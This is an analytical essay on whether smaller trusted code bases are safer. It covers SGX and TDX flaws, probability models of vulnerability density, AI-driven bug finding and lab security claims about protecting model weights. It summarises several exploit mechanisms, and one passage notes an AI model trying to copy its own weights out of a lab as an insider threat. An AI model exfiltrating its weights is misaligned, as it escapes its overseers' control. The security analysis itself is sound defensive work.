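An SGX enclave is the protected part of an application. Developers usually build enclaves with a runtime, a ready-made library that handles everything passing in and out. When the untrusted side passes data by giving the enclave a memory address, the runtime has to check that the address lies outside the enclave, which is the check the door lock's programmer might have forgotten.

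*A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) reports 35 flaws of this general kind in eight open-source runtimes, including Intel's, Microsoft's and Google's. Some flaws involved addresses and lengths that the runtime failed to check. Others involved processor settings. An attacker who calls an enclave controls most of these settings at that moment, so the runtime must reset any that could change how the enclave's code behaves. Van Bulck and colleagues used the flaws to extract complete cryptographic keys. In a later talk, *Ramming Enclave Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder put the total at more than 40.

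The eight runtimes ranged from a small library for a 16-bit processor to one that put much of Linux inside the enclave, and the same types of mistake recurred across them. One runtime was written in Rust, and fixing its flaw required a change to the Rust compiler. Van Bulck and colleagues did not test whether the larger runtimes had more flaws, so their results do not rule out an effect of size. The results do show that small runtimes, and runtimes written in memory-safe languages, can still mishandle the enclave boundary. The 35 flaws received only five CVE numbers.

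Ghosn and Kogias cite the Ahoi attacks against the view that a smaller trusted computing base is safer. These attacks use a different part of the boundary between the protected software and the untrusted host. An attacker who controls the host sends false interrupts or similar notifications to make the protected software do something harmful. The attacks succeeded against complete virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP and against SGX runtimes designed to have little trusted code.

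Ghosn and Kogias attribute the failure of the small runtimes to the need to run existing software, such as the web server NGINX. To support it, the runtimes' developers rewrote parts of an operating system in a much simplified form, without always considering how an attacker might use them. If this explanation is right, rewriting a large, familiar component as a small one can introduce a flaw. The Ahoi attacks show that both kinds of system can fail, but not that they fail equally often.

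### Three reviews of Intel's TDX module

The TDX module is the core of Intel's system for confidential virtual machines. It is in effect a small hypervisor that sits between a customer's virtual machine and the cloud company's hypervisor, which the customer does not have to trust. Outside experts have reviewed the module three times and published their methods, so its security record is better documented than that of most trusted code.

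Google reviewed version 1.0 of Intel TDX before its release (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*). Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5 (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*), and Google also reviewed that version (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*).

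| Review | Version | Duration | Vulnerabilities | Highest severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aktas and colleagues | 1.0 | Nine months | 10 | 9.3 |
| Hania and colleagues | 1.5 | Four months | 6 | 7.9 |
| Swidowski and colleagues | 1.5 | About six months | 5 | 7.9 |

Aktas and colleagues were impressed with the code, and only two of their ten findings were memory-safety flaws. Most were logical mistakes, which they attribute to the complexity of Intel's processors and TDX. A memory-safe language would not have prevented these logical mistakes. None of the ten received a CVE number, because Intel dealt with them before release.

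The most serious flaw was in one of the simplest components, a loader that starts the system and then returns the processor to ordinary software. Aktas and colleagues describe the loader as having an "extremely small attack surface". It accepted almost no input, held no secrets and ran briefly. But as it exited, it restored the ordinary software's settings while it still had special privileges. One of those settings determines where the processor jumps when an error occurs. An attacker could choose that destination and supply an invalid value elsewhere to cause an error before the loader gave up its privileges. The processor would then run the attacker's code with those privileges.

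A line count for TDX would also leave out some of the code that could defeat TDX. Intel's processors run several signed start-up programs in the same privileged mode as this loader, most of them unrelated to TDX, and a flaw in any of them could compromise the others. Another trusted component checks the machine's configuration, and none of the three teams reviewed its source code.

Version 1.5 is a partial test of what happens when trusted code grows. It added 34,862 lines, 8,034 of them definitions and tables. The main purpose was to let cloud companies move a running virtual machine between servers (live migration) and to let customers run one virtual machine inside another. At least seven of the 11 vulnerabilities found in the two later reviews involve live migration.

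The worst flaw that Swidowski and colleagues found lets a malicious host read everything in a customer's virtual machine. The host starts importing the machine, interrupts the import partway, and calls the function that normally creates a new machine, with debugging switched on and another setting deliberately wrong. The call fails but leaves debugging on, which gives the host access once the import resumes. Each function checked its own input, but the way the two interacted created the flaw. The import function was added with live migration.

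This supports the size view, with some qualifications. Seven vulnerabilities in 34,862 lines is about one for every 5,000 lines added, compared with one for every 800 or so in the OpenSSL releases. But people have had much less time to search TDX. Both later teams also concentrated on the new features, so they would have found more flaws there even if the old code was just as bad. Swidowski and colleagues had help from Google's AI model Gemini and a machine that could run TDX, while Aktas and colleagues had neither. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* lists 35 further weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements from Swidowski and colleagues' review.

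These are flaws that reviewers found, not break-ins. Google looked for evidence that attackers had used the five vulnerabilities from its second review against its customers, and found none. The reviews were not exhaustive. In August, Intel (2026) published an advisory about further high-severity flaws in the TDX module, including one in how it checks identity.

### Weaknesses outside the code

Some attacks succeed even if every line of code does what its author intended. Hania and colleagues found one in the design of live migration. When a virtual machine moves, a small helper holds the keys that protect it in transit. Customers can trust the helper only because the virtual machine's attestation record identifies it, but only the helper protects that record during the move.

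A malicious host could therefore create its own virtual machine and helper, export the machine, rewrite the machine's record to match a customer's, and import the machine again. The customer's server would accept the forged record and send its secrets to the host's machine.

Customers could not protect their machines by forbidding migration, because the host could forge the record of a machine that did not allow it. Leaving the migration feature out of TDX would have prevented the attack. Counting the feature's lines of code, or proving that the code matched its design, would not have revealed the problem.

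Side channels are another example. They leak information through effects such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program uses. Programmers can defend against some of them by making sensitive code take the same time whatever the secret is. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, cites the CipherLeaks attack, which broke such code by observing encrypted memory. Swidowski and colleagues excluded leaks through memory access patterns from their review, so its count of five does not cover them.

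The primer also cites Battering RAM, which uses a cheap device inserted between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail, a similar physical attack, intercepts the traffic between the two. In Unmitigated Risk, Hurst attributes TEE.fail to cloud companies' physical access to their servers. Deleting code from the virtual machine would not protect a customer whose provider was willing to open the server.

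Protecting against a hardware weakness sometimes requires extra code. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change value. One version of TDX uses a single bit to mark memory as private, so changing that bit could expose the contents. Aktas and colleagues consider memory with error correction a sufficient defence, but the trusted software must then keep error correction switched on. They found a flaw that allowed it to be switched off.

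Hurst's certificate service shows how a designer might accept more trusted code to reduce these dangers. To limit side channels, Hurst ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which give each enclave its own processor cores and memory, instead of on SGX or TDX, where protected code shares more hardware with other software. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* puts the trusted code of Nitro Enclaves in the millions of lines, because each includes a whole Linux kernel. SGX would require less trusted code but leave the service more exposed to side channels.

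### Is small size necessary?

Heiser (2014) argues in *Security Fiasco* that a kernel must be small to be secure, but that a small kernel can still be insecure. A smaller trusted base makes reasonable security more feasible, and seL4's proofs were possible only because it is small, but the design still has to be right.

Heiser's example was Fiasco.OC, a microkernel of 20,000 to 35,000 lines that some people were promoting as a basis for national security systems. It gave each isolated part of a system its own pool of memory but managed all the pools through one shared structure. Researchers in Berlin showed that two programs forbidden to communicate could use this structure to signal each other, and that one part of the system could stop another from working. Heiser found their scenario for the secret signalling unconvincing but considered the second problem a clear security failure.

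Heiser attributed the signalling through stored data in Fiasco.OC to a design that put decisions about sharing memory inside the kernel instead of leaving them to programs outside it. He did not blame the kernel's size, although it was two to three times as large as seL4. seL4's proofs rule out this kind of signalling, but not signalling through timing, which Heiser thought nobody could prevent completely.

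The TrustZone, enclave and TDX flaws all support the claim that small size is not sufficient for security. It is less clear what evidence would count against the claim that small size is necessary. A small system's failure would not, and supporters of the claim can say that a large system has survived for years because nobody has attacked it hard enough. The large system's record also could not settle the matter because Heiser did not specify how small a system must be or how much security it should have.

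Heiser made an exception to his claim for "dramatic technological advances", which he expected to be many years away. AI-written proofs may be such an advance. If someone proved that a hypervisor of a million lines kept its virtual machines apart, as seL4's proofs do for a kernel of about 10,000 lines, small size would no longer be necessary for that kind of assurance. The proofs of 2026 do not go that far, because those for large libraries cover only narrow properties and the deeper ones for xv6 cover fewer than 7,000 lines.

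The more modest claim that smaller systems are harder to break, other things being equal, is easier to test. The two versions of TDX have the same maker, language and purpose. Separate teams could search each version with the same tools and time limit, counting only flaws that expose a customer's data. If the teams searching version 1.5 took as long to find such a flaw as those searching 1.0, that would be evidence that the extra 34,862 lines had not made the newer version easier to break.

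## How much does a smaller code base lower the chance of compromise?

A simple probability model shows why the same cut in trusted code can protect one system well but barely help another. Its inputs are the amount of trusted code and the density of usable vulnerabilities, meaning exploitable ones that the attacker can find.

### The basic model

Let S be the size of the code in thousands of lines, and let d be the average number of usable vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Divide the code into n equal pieces, so small that none is likely to contain more than one usable vulnerability. Each piece then has a chance of dS/n of containing one. If the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − dS/n)^n, which approaches e^(−dS) as the pieces shrink. The chance of at least one usable vulnerability is therefore

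P = 1 − e^(−dS)

Suppose that d is 0.01, or one usable vulnerability per 100,000 lines. Nobody has measured d, but this value is not absurd. OpenSSL's releases introduced about 1.2 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and attackers exploit around 1 percent of disclosed vulnerabilities. Multiplying these gives about 0.01 per thousand lines.

| Lines of trusted code | P if d is 0.01 | P if d is 0.1 |
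|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If d is 0.01, cutting a system from 100,000 lines to 10,000 lowers P from 63 to 9.5 percent. Cutting one from 20 million lines to 1 million removes over 200 times as much code but lowers P by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An attacker needs only one usable vulnerability, and the million-line system would still have about ten.

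The benefit of halving the code depends on the product dS, the expected number of usable vulnerabilities. Halving helps most when dS is about 1.4, where it lowers P from 75 to 50 percent. It changes P very little when dS is much larger, because the system will almost certainly still have a usable vulnerability, or much smaller, because the system probably had none to begin with.

### Does AI make excess code more of a liability?

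If AI lets attackers find and exploit ten times as many of the flaws in existing code, d rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The chance that a 10,000-line system has a usable vulnerability then rises from 9.5 percent to 63 percent, and its owner would have to cut it to 1,000 lines to get back to 9.5 percent.

Dai Zovi's argument was about excess code in particular. Take a system with 10,000 lines that it needs and 10,000 that it doesn't.

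| Density (d) | P with needed code only | P with excess code too | Risk added by the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 points |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 points |
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost none |

The first tenfold rise in d multiplies the risk that the excess code adds by almost nine, close to what Dai Zovi supposed. The second multiplies it by only 2.7, and the third reduces it to almost zero, because by then the needed code alone is almost certain to contain a usable vulnerability. Dai Zovi's claim is therefore about right for small, well-made systems. For a system that attackers can already break, better AI makes modest trimming less useful, and only a drastic cut would help.

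### How much more can AI find?

The density d combines the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines, the share of them that an attacker finds, and the share of those found that the attacker can exploit. Better AI doesn't change the number of vulnerabilities in existing code, but it raises both shares.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) provides a rare measurement of the share of bugs found, because different models searched the same code. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often without causing a crash. The researchers took 21 logic bugs that people had disclosed since 2016, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png, and gave each model the unpatched source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs,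 Claude Opus 4.5 found five and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The density of findable bugs rose fifteenfold, but the exact factor is unreliable because the oldest model found only one bug. Many logic bugs also have no effect on security.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more cautious about discovery. It reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The number of severe vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer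 tool that other AI scanners had already examined.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well a model builds attacks. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

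These results make a tenfold rise in d plausible for an attacker with the best models. Recorded exploitation had risen by only about 70 percent by August 2026, so most attackers had evidently not come close to a tenfold rise.

### Clustered vulnerabilities and uncertain density

The basic model scatters vulnerabilities evenly, but real ones come in clusters. Of the CVE records that Anthropic had published from its search of open-source projects by 2 November, more than a third were in just three projects. The encryption library wolfSSL had 13, while the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice had 12 each. (Uneven searching and uneven publication may explain part of this.)

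If vulnerabilities come in clusters of five on average, and the clusters are scattered at random, then P is 1 − e^(−dS/5). P is lower at every size than it would be without clustering, because the same number of vulnerabilities leaves more code clean. Clustering also makes the choice of what to delete more important. Removing the one bad component gets rid of a whole cluster, which may be more than a developer would achieve by removing twice as much good code.

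Uncertainty about d has a different effect. If an engineer thinks d is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the right P is the average of the P values calculated from each, not the P calculated from the average d.

| Lines of trusted code | Basic model | Clusters of five | Uncertain d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 million | over 99% | 86% | 88% |
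| 20 million | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Allowing for uncertainty about the quality of the code makes P change more gradually with code size. Cutting the code from 100,000 lines to 10,000 now lowers P by 33 points instead of 54, and the 10,000-line system looks much less safe than before, because its code might be ten times worse than the engineer's middle guess. But cutting the code from 20 million lines to a million now lowers P by about 12 points, because if the code is very good, a million lines have a fair chance of containing nothing an attacker can use, while 20 million lines have almost no chance of that.

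### Attackers with limited budgets

So far the attacker has searched everything. An attacker who can afford to search only B thousand lines gets

P = 1 − e^(−d × min(S, B))

where min(S, B) is the smaller of the two numbers. If B is 10 and d is 0.01, P is 9.5 percent for a program of 10,000 lines and for one of 20 million. Cutting the larger program achieves nothing until it is shorter than 10,000 lines.

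If AI lets an attacker search ten times as much code with the same resources, but no more thoroughly, B rises to 100. P stays the same for the small program, because the attacker could already search all of it, but rises to 63 percent for the large one. Excess code therefore becomes more dangerous in large systems when AI mainly increases how much code attackers can search, whereas in the earlier result, AI that mainly found subtler flaws made it more dangerous in small systems.

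Searching code for vulnerabilities has become very cheap. The security company Echo ran three models once each over three popular open-source libraries. This cost roughly $22 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). The models rated 55 findings as high or critical in severity. Echo confirmed that rating for 31 of them, at about $11 each for the use of the models, excluding the cost of checking the findings. Of the other 24, 13 did not work at all and 11 did much less damage than the model had predicted.

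A cost per bug calculated from three libraries may not apply to an operating system. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two bug-finding systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript, but gives no cost per bug because Google had not tuned either system to reduce that cost.

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so attackers can download it and run it without its maker's permission. Antipov (2026), in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5*, reports that models in the GLM family found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, with an average age of 26.6 years. An attacker with such a model can probably afford to search all the code in an ordinary library, so the cost of building a reliable attack may matter more than the cost of searching.

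Cutting code also helps less if attackers use the time they save to search the remaining code again. An attacker can search 10,000 lines ten times with the effort of searching 100,000 lines once, and repeated searches find flaws that a single search misses.

### Defenders who find the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models. If they fix a share r of the usable vulnerabilities before anyone attacks, their density falls from d to d(1 − r). Fixing 90 percent of them in a system of 100,000 lines lowers P to 9.5 percent, the same as cutting the system to 10,000 lines would.

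Mozilla comes closest to showing that this is possible on a large program. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It took more than 100 people to write and review the fixes Mozilla shipped, and by May its engineers still did not think they had found every bug. Nobody can calculate r from these figures without an estimate of how many bugs remain.

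AI that speeds up both sides might seem to cancel out. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of a per year, defenders find it at a rate of b, and a fix takes L years to write and reach users. Defenders win only if they find the flaw first, which has a chance of b/(a + b), and attackers then also fail to find it during the delay, which has a chance of e^(−aL). The chance that attackers get to use the flaw is

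1 − (b/(a + b)) × e^(−aL)

If a is 0.1, b is 0.9 and the delay is three months, attackers get to use 12 percent of the flaws. If AI multiplies both rates by ten and the delay stays at three months, they get to use 30 percent. The usable density has then risen by a factor of about 2.5 instead of ten. Cutting the delay to nine days would bring the figure back to 12 percent. (If AI sped up only the attackers, they would get to use 63 percent.)

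Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) states that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many defenders cannot yet do this. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real, although that includes flaws in code that attackers cannot normally reach. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. It knew of 629 patches, equal to 1.7 percent of the candidates, and a published patch protects only the users who install it. Even a rich company can fall behind, as ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reported of Microsoft.

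AI could also write the patches, but its patches have often been poor. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models rarely closed every known route to an attack without changing what the program did. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying fault. Newer models may do better.

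Faulty patches raise P substantially in the model. Suppose defenders find 90 percent of the usable vulnerabilities, but only 70 percent of their patches work and one patch in ten adds a new usable vulnerability. The density then falls to 46 percent of its old value, compared with 10 percent with perfect patches, and P for a system of 100,000 lines is 37 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

Deleting code avoids the delay of patching and most of the risk of a bad patch. A proof can have a similar effect without deleting anything. Anthropic and Theorem proved that a library cannot crash under stated conditions, which reduced the density of crash-causing flaws to zero under those conditions, regardless of the library's length.

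### Layers that must all fail

An attacker may need a vulnerability in every layer of a system's defences, such as both Firefox and its sandbox. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing.

If a million-line program runs inside a sandbox whose barrier depends on 10,000 lines, and d is 0.01, the program almost certainly has a usable vulnerability. The barrier has only a 9.5 percent chance of having one, so the overall chance of compromise is also 9.5 percent. Cutting 900,000 lines from the program lowers the overall chance to 6.0 percent, while cutting 9,000 lines from the barrier lowers it to 1.0 percent. This is a good reason to keep the barrier small and worry less about the size of the program behind it.

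Layered designs also lose more protection when attackers improve. The chance that two 10,000-line layers both fail is 0.9 percent when d is 0.01 and 40 percent, or 44 times as high, when d is 0.1. Dai Zovi's multiplier is too low for this case because the attacker's advantage raises each layer's chance of failure, and those chances are multiplied together.

The layers may also fail together. If one team built both, the quality of one layer is evidence about the quality of the other. If both layers share the uncertain d from before, the chance that both fail is 14 percent, compared with 6 percent if their failures are treated as independent.

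In earlier years, researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla stopped fixing these flaws one at a time and made the templates unchangeable by default. Mozilla's logs show that AI models tried this route many times during the 2026 search and failed. The change removed a whole family of usable vulnerabilities from the sandbox without reducing the amount of code. However, AI models did find a bug in another barrier, RLBox, which Firefox uses to confine outside libraries. The bug was in the code that checks data coming out of the confined part.

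### When large cuts in large systems still pay

Cutting the code from 20 million lines to a million barely lowers P because d is high enough to leave ten usable vulnerabilities. If defenders first fix 99 percent of the usable vulnerabilities, so that d is 0.0001, the same cut lowers P from 86 to 9.5 percent. Fixing vulnerabilities and deleting code therefore work better together than either does alone. A company with a huge, badly maintained product would gain little from either until it had done a lot of the other.

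Cutting a lot of code can also delay a compromise. P covers a single fixed period, and a system that attackers will certainly break someday may still last long enough to be useful. Suppose attackers take an average of ten years to find any given usable vulnerability. On average, they will find the first one in about 18 days if the system has 200, and in a year if it has ten. A year may be enough to replace the system or fix several of the ten. The smaller system's owner also has 190 fewer vulnerabilities to fix and much less code to review or prove correct.

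### A bound on the failure rate

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives reliability engineers an upper bound on how often a program can be expected to fail after a period of use. The bound falls in proportion to the amount of code removed, however large the system is.

Suppose a program starts with N faults, and people use it for a time T, fixing each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of surviving that long. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore λe^(−λT). This is small if λ is large, because somebody will almost certainly have found and fixed the fault, and also if λ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes trouble. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. Adding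 up all the faults gives

failure rate ≤ N/(eT)

A program with ten faults and 1,000 hours of use should fail at most about once every 272 hours on average. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes failures. If the number of faults is proportional to code size, cutting a program from 20 million lines to one million lowers the maximum failure rate by a factor of 20.

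Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, showed that when the number of faults N is uncertain, using its average value errs on the safe side. They also considered programs so small that they may have no faults. If there is a 10 percent chance of a single fault, the program has at least a 97.5 percent chance of surviving another period as long as the first, and at least a 90 percent chance of never failing. Large programs rarely have a comparable assurance of never failing, because nobody can plausibly argue that they started with no faults.

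The bound assumes that people keep using the program in the same way, but an attacker uses it differently. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated the effect of a change in use on a tiny program with a shared opening segment and two branches, all of equal length. Testing sends 99 percent of the runs down one branch and 1 percent down the other. If real use splits evenly between them, the bound rises 17-fold, because half the runs go through code that testing barely covered.

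An attacker can raise the bound much further than that by sending input that ordinary visitors rarely send. In the invented remote-access server, a stranger could reach 1,500 lines, 600 of which read old keys. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 has an old key. An attacker who sends only old keys runs those 600 lines 10,000 times as often as ordinary visitors do, and by Bishop's formula the bound rises by a factor of about 4,000. If no ordinary visitor had ever sent an old key, the formula would give no bound.

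Even this is too optimistic, because Bishop assumes that faulty code fails in proportion to how often it runs. An attacker who has read the code can choose the one value that makes it fail and send it every time. Attackers also don't report the failures they cause. If a fault has to cause m failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes mN/(eT), and m could be very large for a spy whose attacks go unnoticed.

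Defenders could still use the formula if T measured hostile searching instead of ordinary use. If they run the attackers' own tools for 1,000 hours and fix every flaw they find, N/(eT) limits how fast more runs of the same tools should find further flaws. That limit doesn't apply to a new kind of tool. A long record of fuzzing, for example, doesn't limit what a model that reads code will find. In Anthropic's test of logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reading and testing the code on its own initiative, and none when it was helping a fuzzer.

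### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The probability model and the bound both depend on the number of flaws in the code, which a line count estimates only crudely. Capture-recapture, the method behind the earlier example of two review teams, estimates that number from the overlap between the teams' lists of flaws. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

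Suppose one review finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

total = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

The reviews found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. With such small numbers, the estimate could easily be off by seven or more in either direction. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of finding and using each of the 12, the chance of finding and using at least one would be 72 percent.

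The estimate is too low if the reviews share blind spots. If the code had another 30 flaws that neither review could detect, the two lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60. An attacker with a different method would then have 42 flaws to look for instead of 12. Flaws that are easy to find also lower the estimate, though by less, because they inflate the overlap.

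Groß compared two very different methods of finding vulnerabilities in V8. From April to September 2026, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 and Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. If that overlap is a share of the combined list, both methods found about 16 of the same vulnerabilities, and the estimated total is about 100. But Google's records miss some duplicates, because two reports of the same bug can look different, and this makes the estimate too high. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at about 60 percent, which would imply a total of about 54. Blind spots that the two methods share have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low.

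In Echo's comparison of three AI models, the lists hardly overlapped. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one model had found 100 of these, two models had found 20, and all three had found one. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the total in such cases:

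121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

At least 167 issues would then remain in three libraries that researchers had studied for years. The number may be lower, because some of the 121 were not real flaws, and false alarms rarely appear on two lists. Each model also ran only once, so some of the disagreement was due to chance. Smith describes a flaw that only Claude found. GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol had read it while looking for another kind of attack.

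AI models may share blind spots even if the flaws they find in popular libraries overlap little. Schneier and Lie point out that the models do best on software similar to their training code, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Schneier and Lie expect worse results on industrial control systems, medical devices and old embedded software. Several models could search such a system, find the same few flaws and produce a low estimate. An attacker who knew the field could then guide the same models to flaws that none of them had found alone.

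## How AI labs should use code-size figures in security claims

Calculations like these need a line count, a description of the attacker and the results of a serious search for vulnerabilities. Public descriptions of the systems that protect AI models seldom include all three. The most valuable thing in such a system is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's permission. Labs and standards writers want the software around the weights to be small, but they mostly describe its size with adjectives rather than numbers.

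### Adjectives and numbers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lab could defend its most important models against the most capable states. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. The draft, dated March and released in May, confines decrypted weights to "Weight Enclaves", separate networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Only programs that the lab has tested and signed may run in these enclaves.

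*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for running a model on rented computers. The design uses a trusted execution environment to stop the cloud company from copying the weights or reading what customers ask the model.

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes equipment for checking whether rival governments are keeping an agreement on AI in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Network taps in a data centre would record cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, and inspectors could later demand to check random samples. Each side would expect the other to attack the taps, so Cankaya wants them to use logic that nobody can reprogram.

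Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduced the servers that run AI models for iPhones when a request is too demanding for the phone. Apple based the servers' operating system on part of the software in its phones and Macs, leaving out remote log-in and general-purpose logging. *bare-sgx*, the summary of a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describes a framework for building very small SGX enclaves.

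| Source | Wording | Figure given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | "only minimal necessary software" | None |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Outside code "reduced to a minimum" | None |
| Cankaya | "as minimalistic as possible"; "practically zero attack surface" | None |
| Apple | "an extremely narrow attack surface" | None |
| FOSDEM | "a truly minimal trusted computing base" | "often just a few pages" |

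Each page in the last row is 4,096 bytes of computer memory. The compiled code of Bao, the smallest hypervisor that Martins and Pinto measured, would fill about 15 pages, so these enclaves are tiny. But the figure covers only the enclave, and a full count would include the compiler and the processor's trusted software.

The SL5 draft is much more exact about other protections. It requires the metal racks around the most sensitive computers to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies. An inspector can measure that but not whether software is "minimal", though they could at least check the list of permitted programs, which the draft also requires.

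Some of these adjectives are backed by a careful design. To check that a model produced a given answer, Cankaya's inspectors would have to rerun the model on fast, complicated hardware that they don't trust. They would send this hardware the question but not the answer that the data centre's owner had reported, and a small trusted device would then compare the two answers. Compromised hardware could not fake a match because it would not have the reported answer. The design keeps most of the complexity out of the trusted computing base for this check, so a line count for the small device would be informative. Cankaya concedes that the programmable parts of the system will need larger trusted bases.

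IFP, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that leading AI labs can have up to billions of lines of code. The estimate is rough, and IFP does not specify which code it covers. If a lab has a billion lines of code and advertises a 45,000-line server, the advertised figure covers about one line in 22,000. The rest may include the programs that build, sign and install the server's software.

### What a security case adds

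A security case is a structured argument that links a security claim to its evidence and assumptions. For the door lock, the main claim might be that a stranger at the keypad gets only three guesses. This depends on three narrower claims: that the Secure half counts every wrong attempt, that nothing else can reset the count, and that the chip keeps the two halves apart. Tests could support the first of these, a line-by-line review the second, and the chip maker's documents the third. The case would also state the assumption that the stranger does not open the casing.

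A small codebase makes it more believable that the reviewers read all the code that could reset the count, but it does not directly show that the lock is hard to open.

OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are closely related to security cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defined them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined its safeguards: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Evidence that these safeguards work could form part of a safety case.

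A safety case covers the harm a system might cause, while a security case covers attacks on it. The two overlap if an AI model tries to copy its own weights out of the lab, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat.

### Repairing a claim, starting with the boundary

Suppose a lab announces, "Our weight server trusts 45,000 lines, 98% fewer than Linux, so it resists state attackers." The lab, its server and all figures about them below are invented. The procedure here for repairing such a claim combines the evidence on counting, reachability, vulnerability density and searches. Several of its steps have precedents in the documents above, but none of those documents proposes a full procedure.

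The lab first has to state the security policy, which here is that no outsider obtains a usable copy of the weights. The lab's engineers then list everything whose failure could violate that policy.

| Component | Lines | Included in the 45,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own code | 45,000 | Yes |
| Cryptographic library | 140,000 | No |
| Machine-learning framework and other libraries | 1,200,000 | No |
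| Cut-down Linux kernel | 900,000 | No |
| Driver for the AI accelerator | 300,000 | No |
| Server firmware | 600,000 | No |
| Accelerator firmware | Unknown | No |

The lab compared its code with Linux, but it was also running Linux on the same server. The known total is about 3.2 million lines, 71 times the advertised figure.

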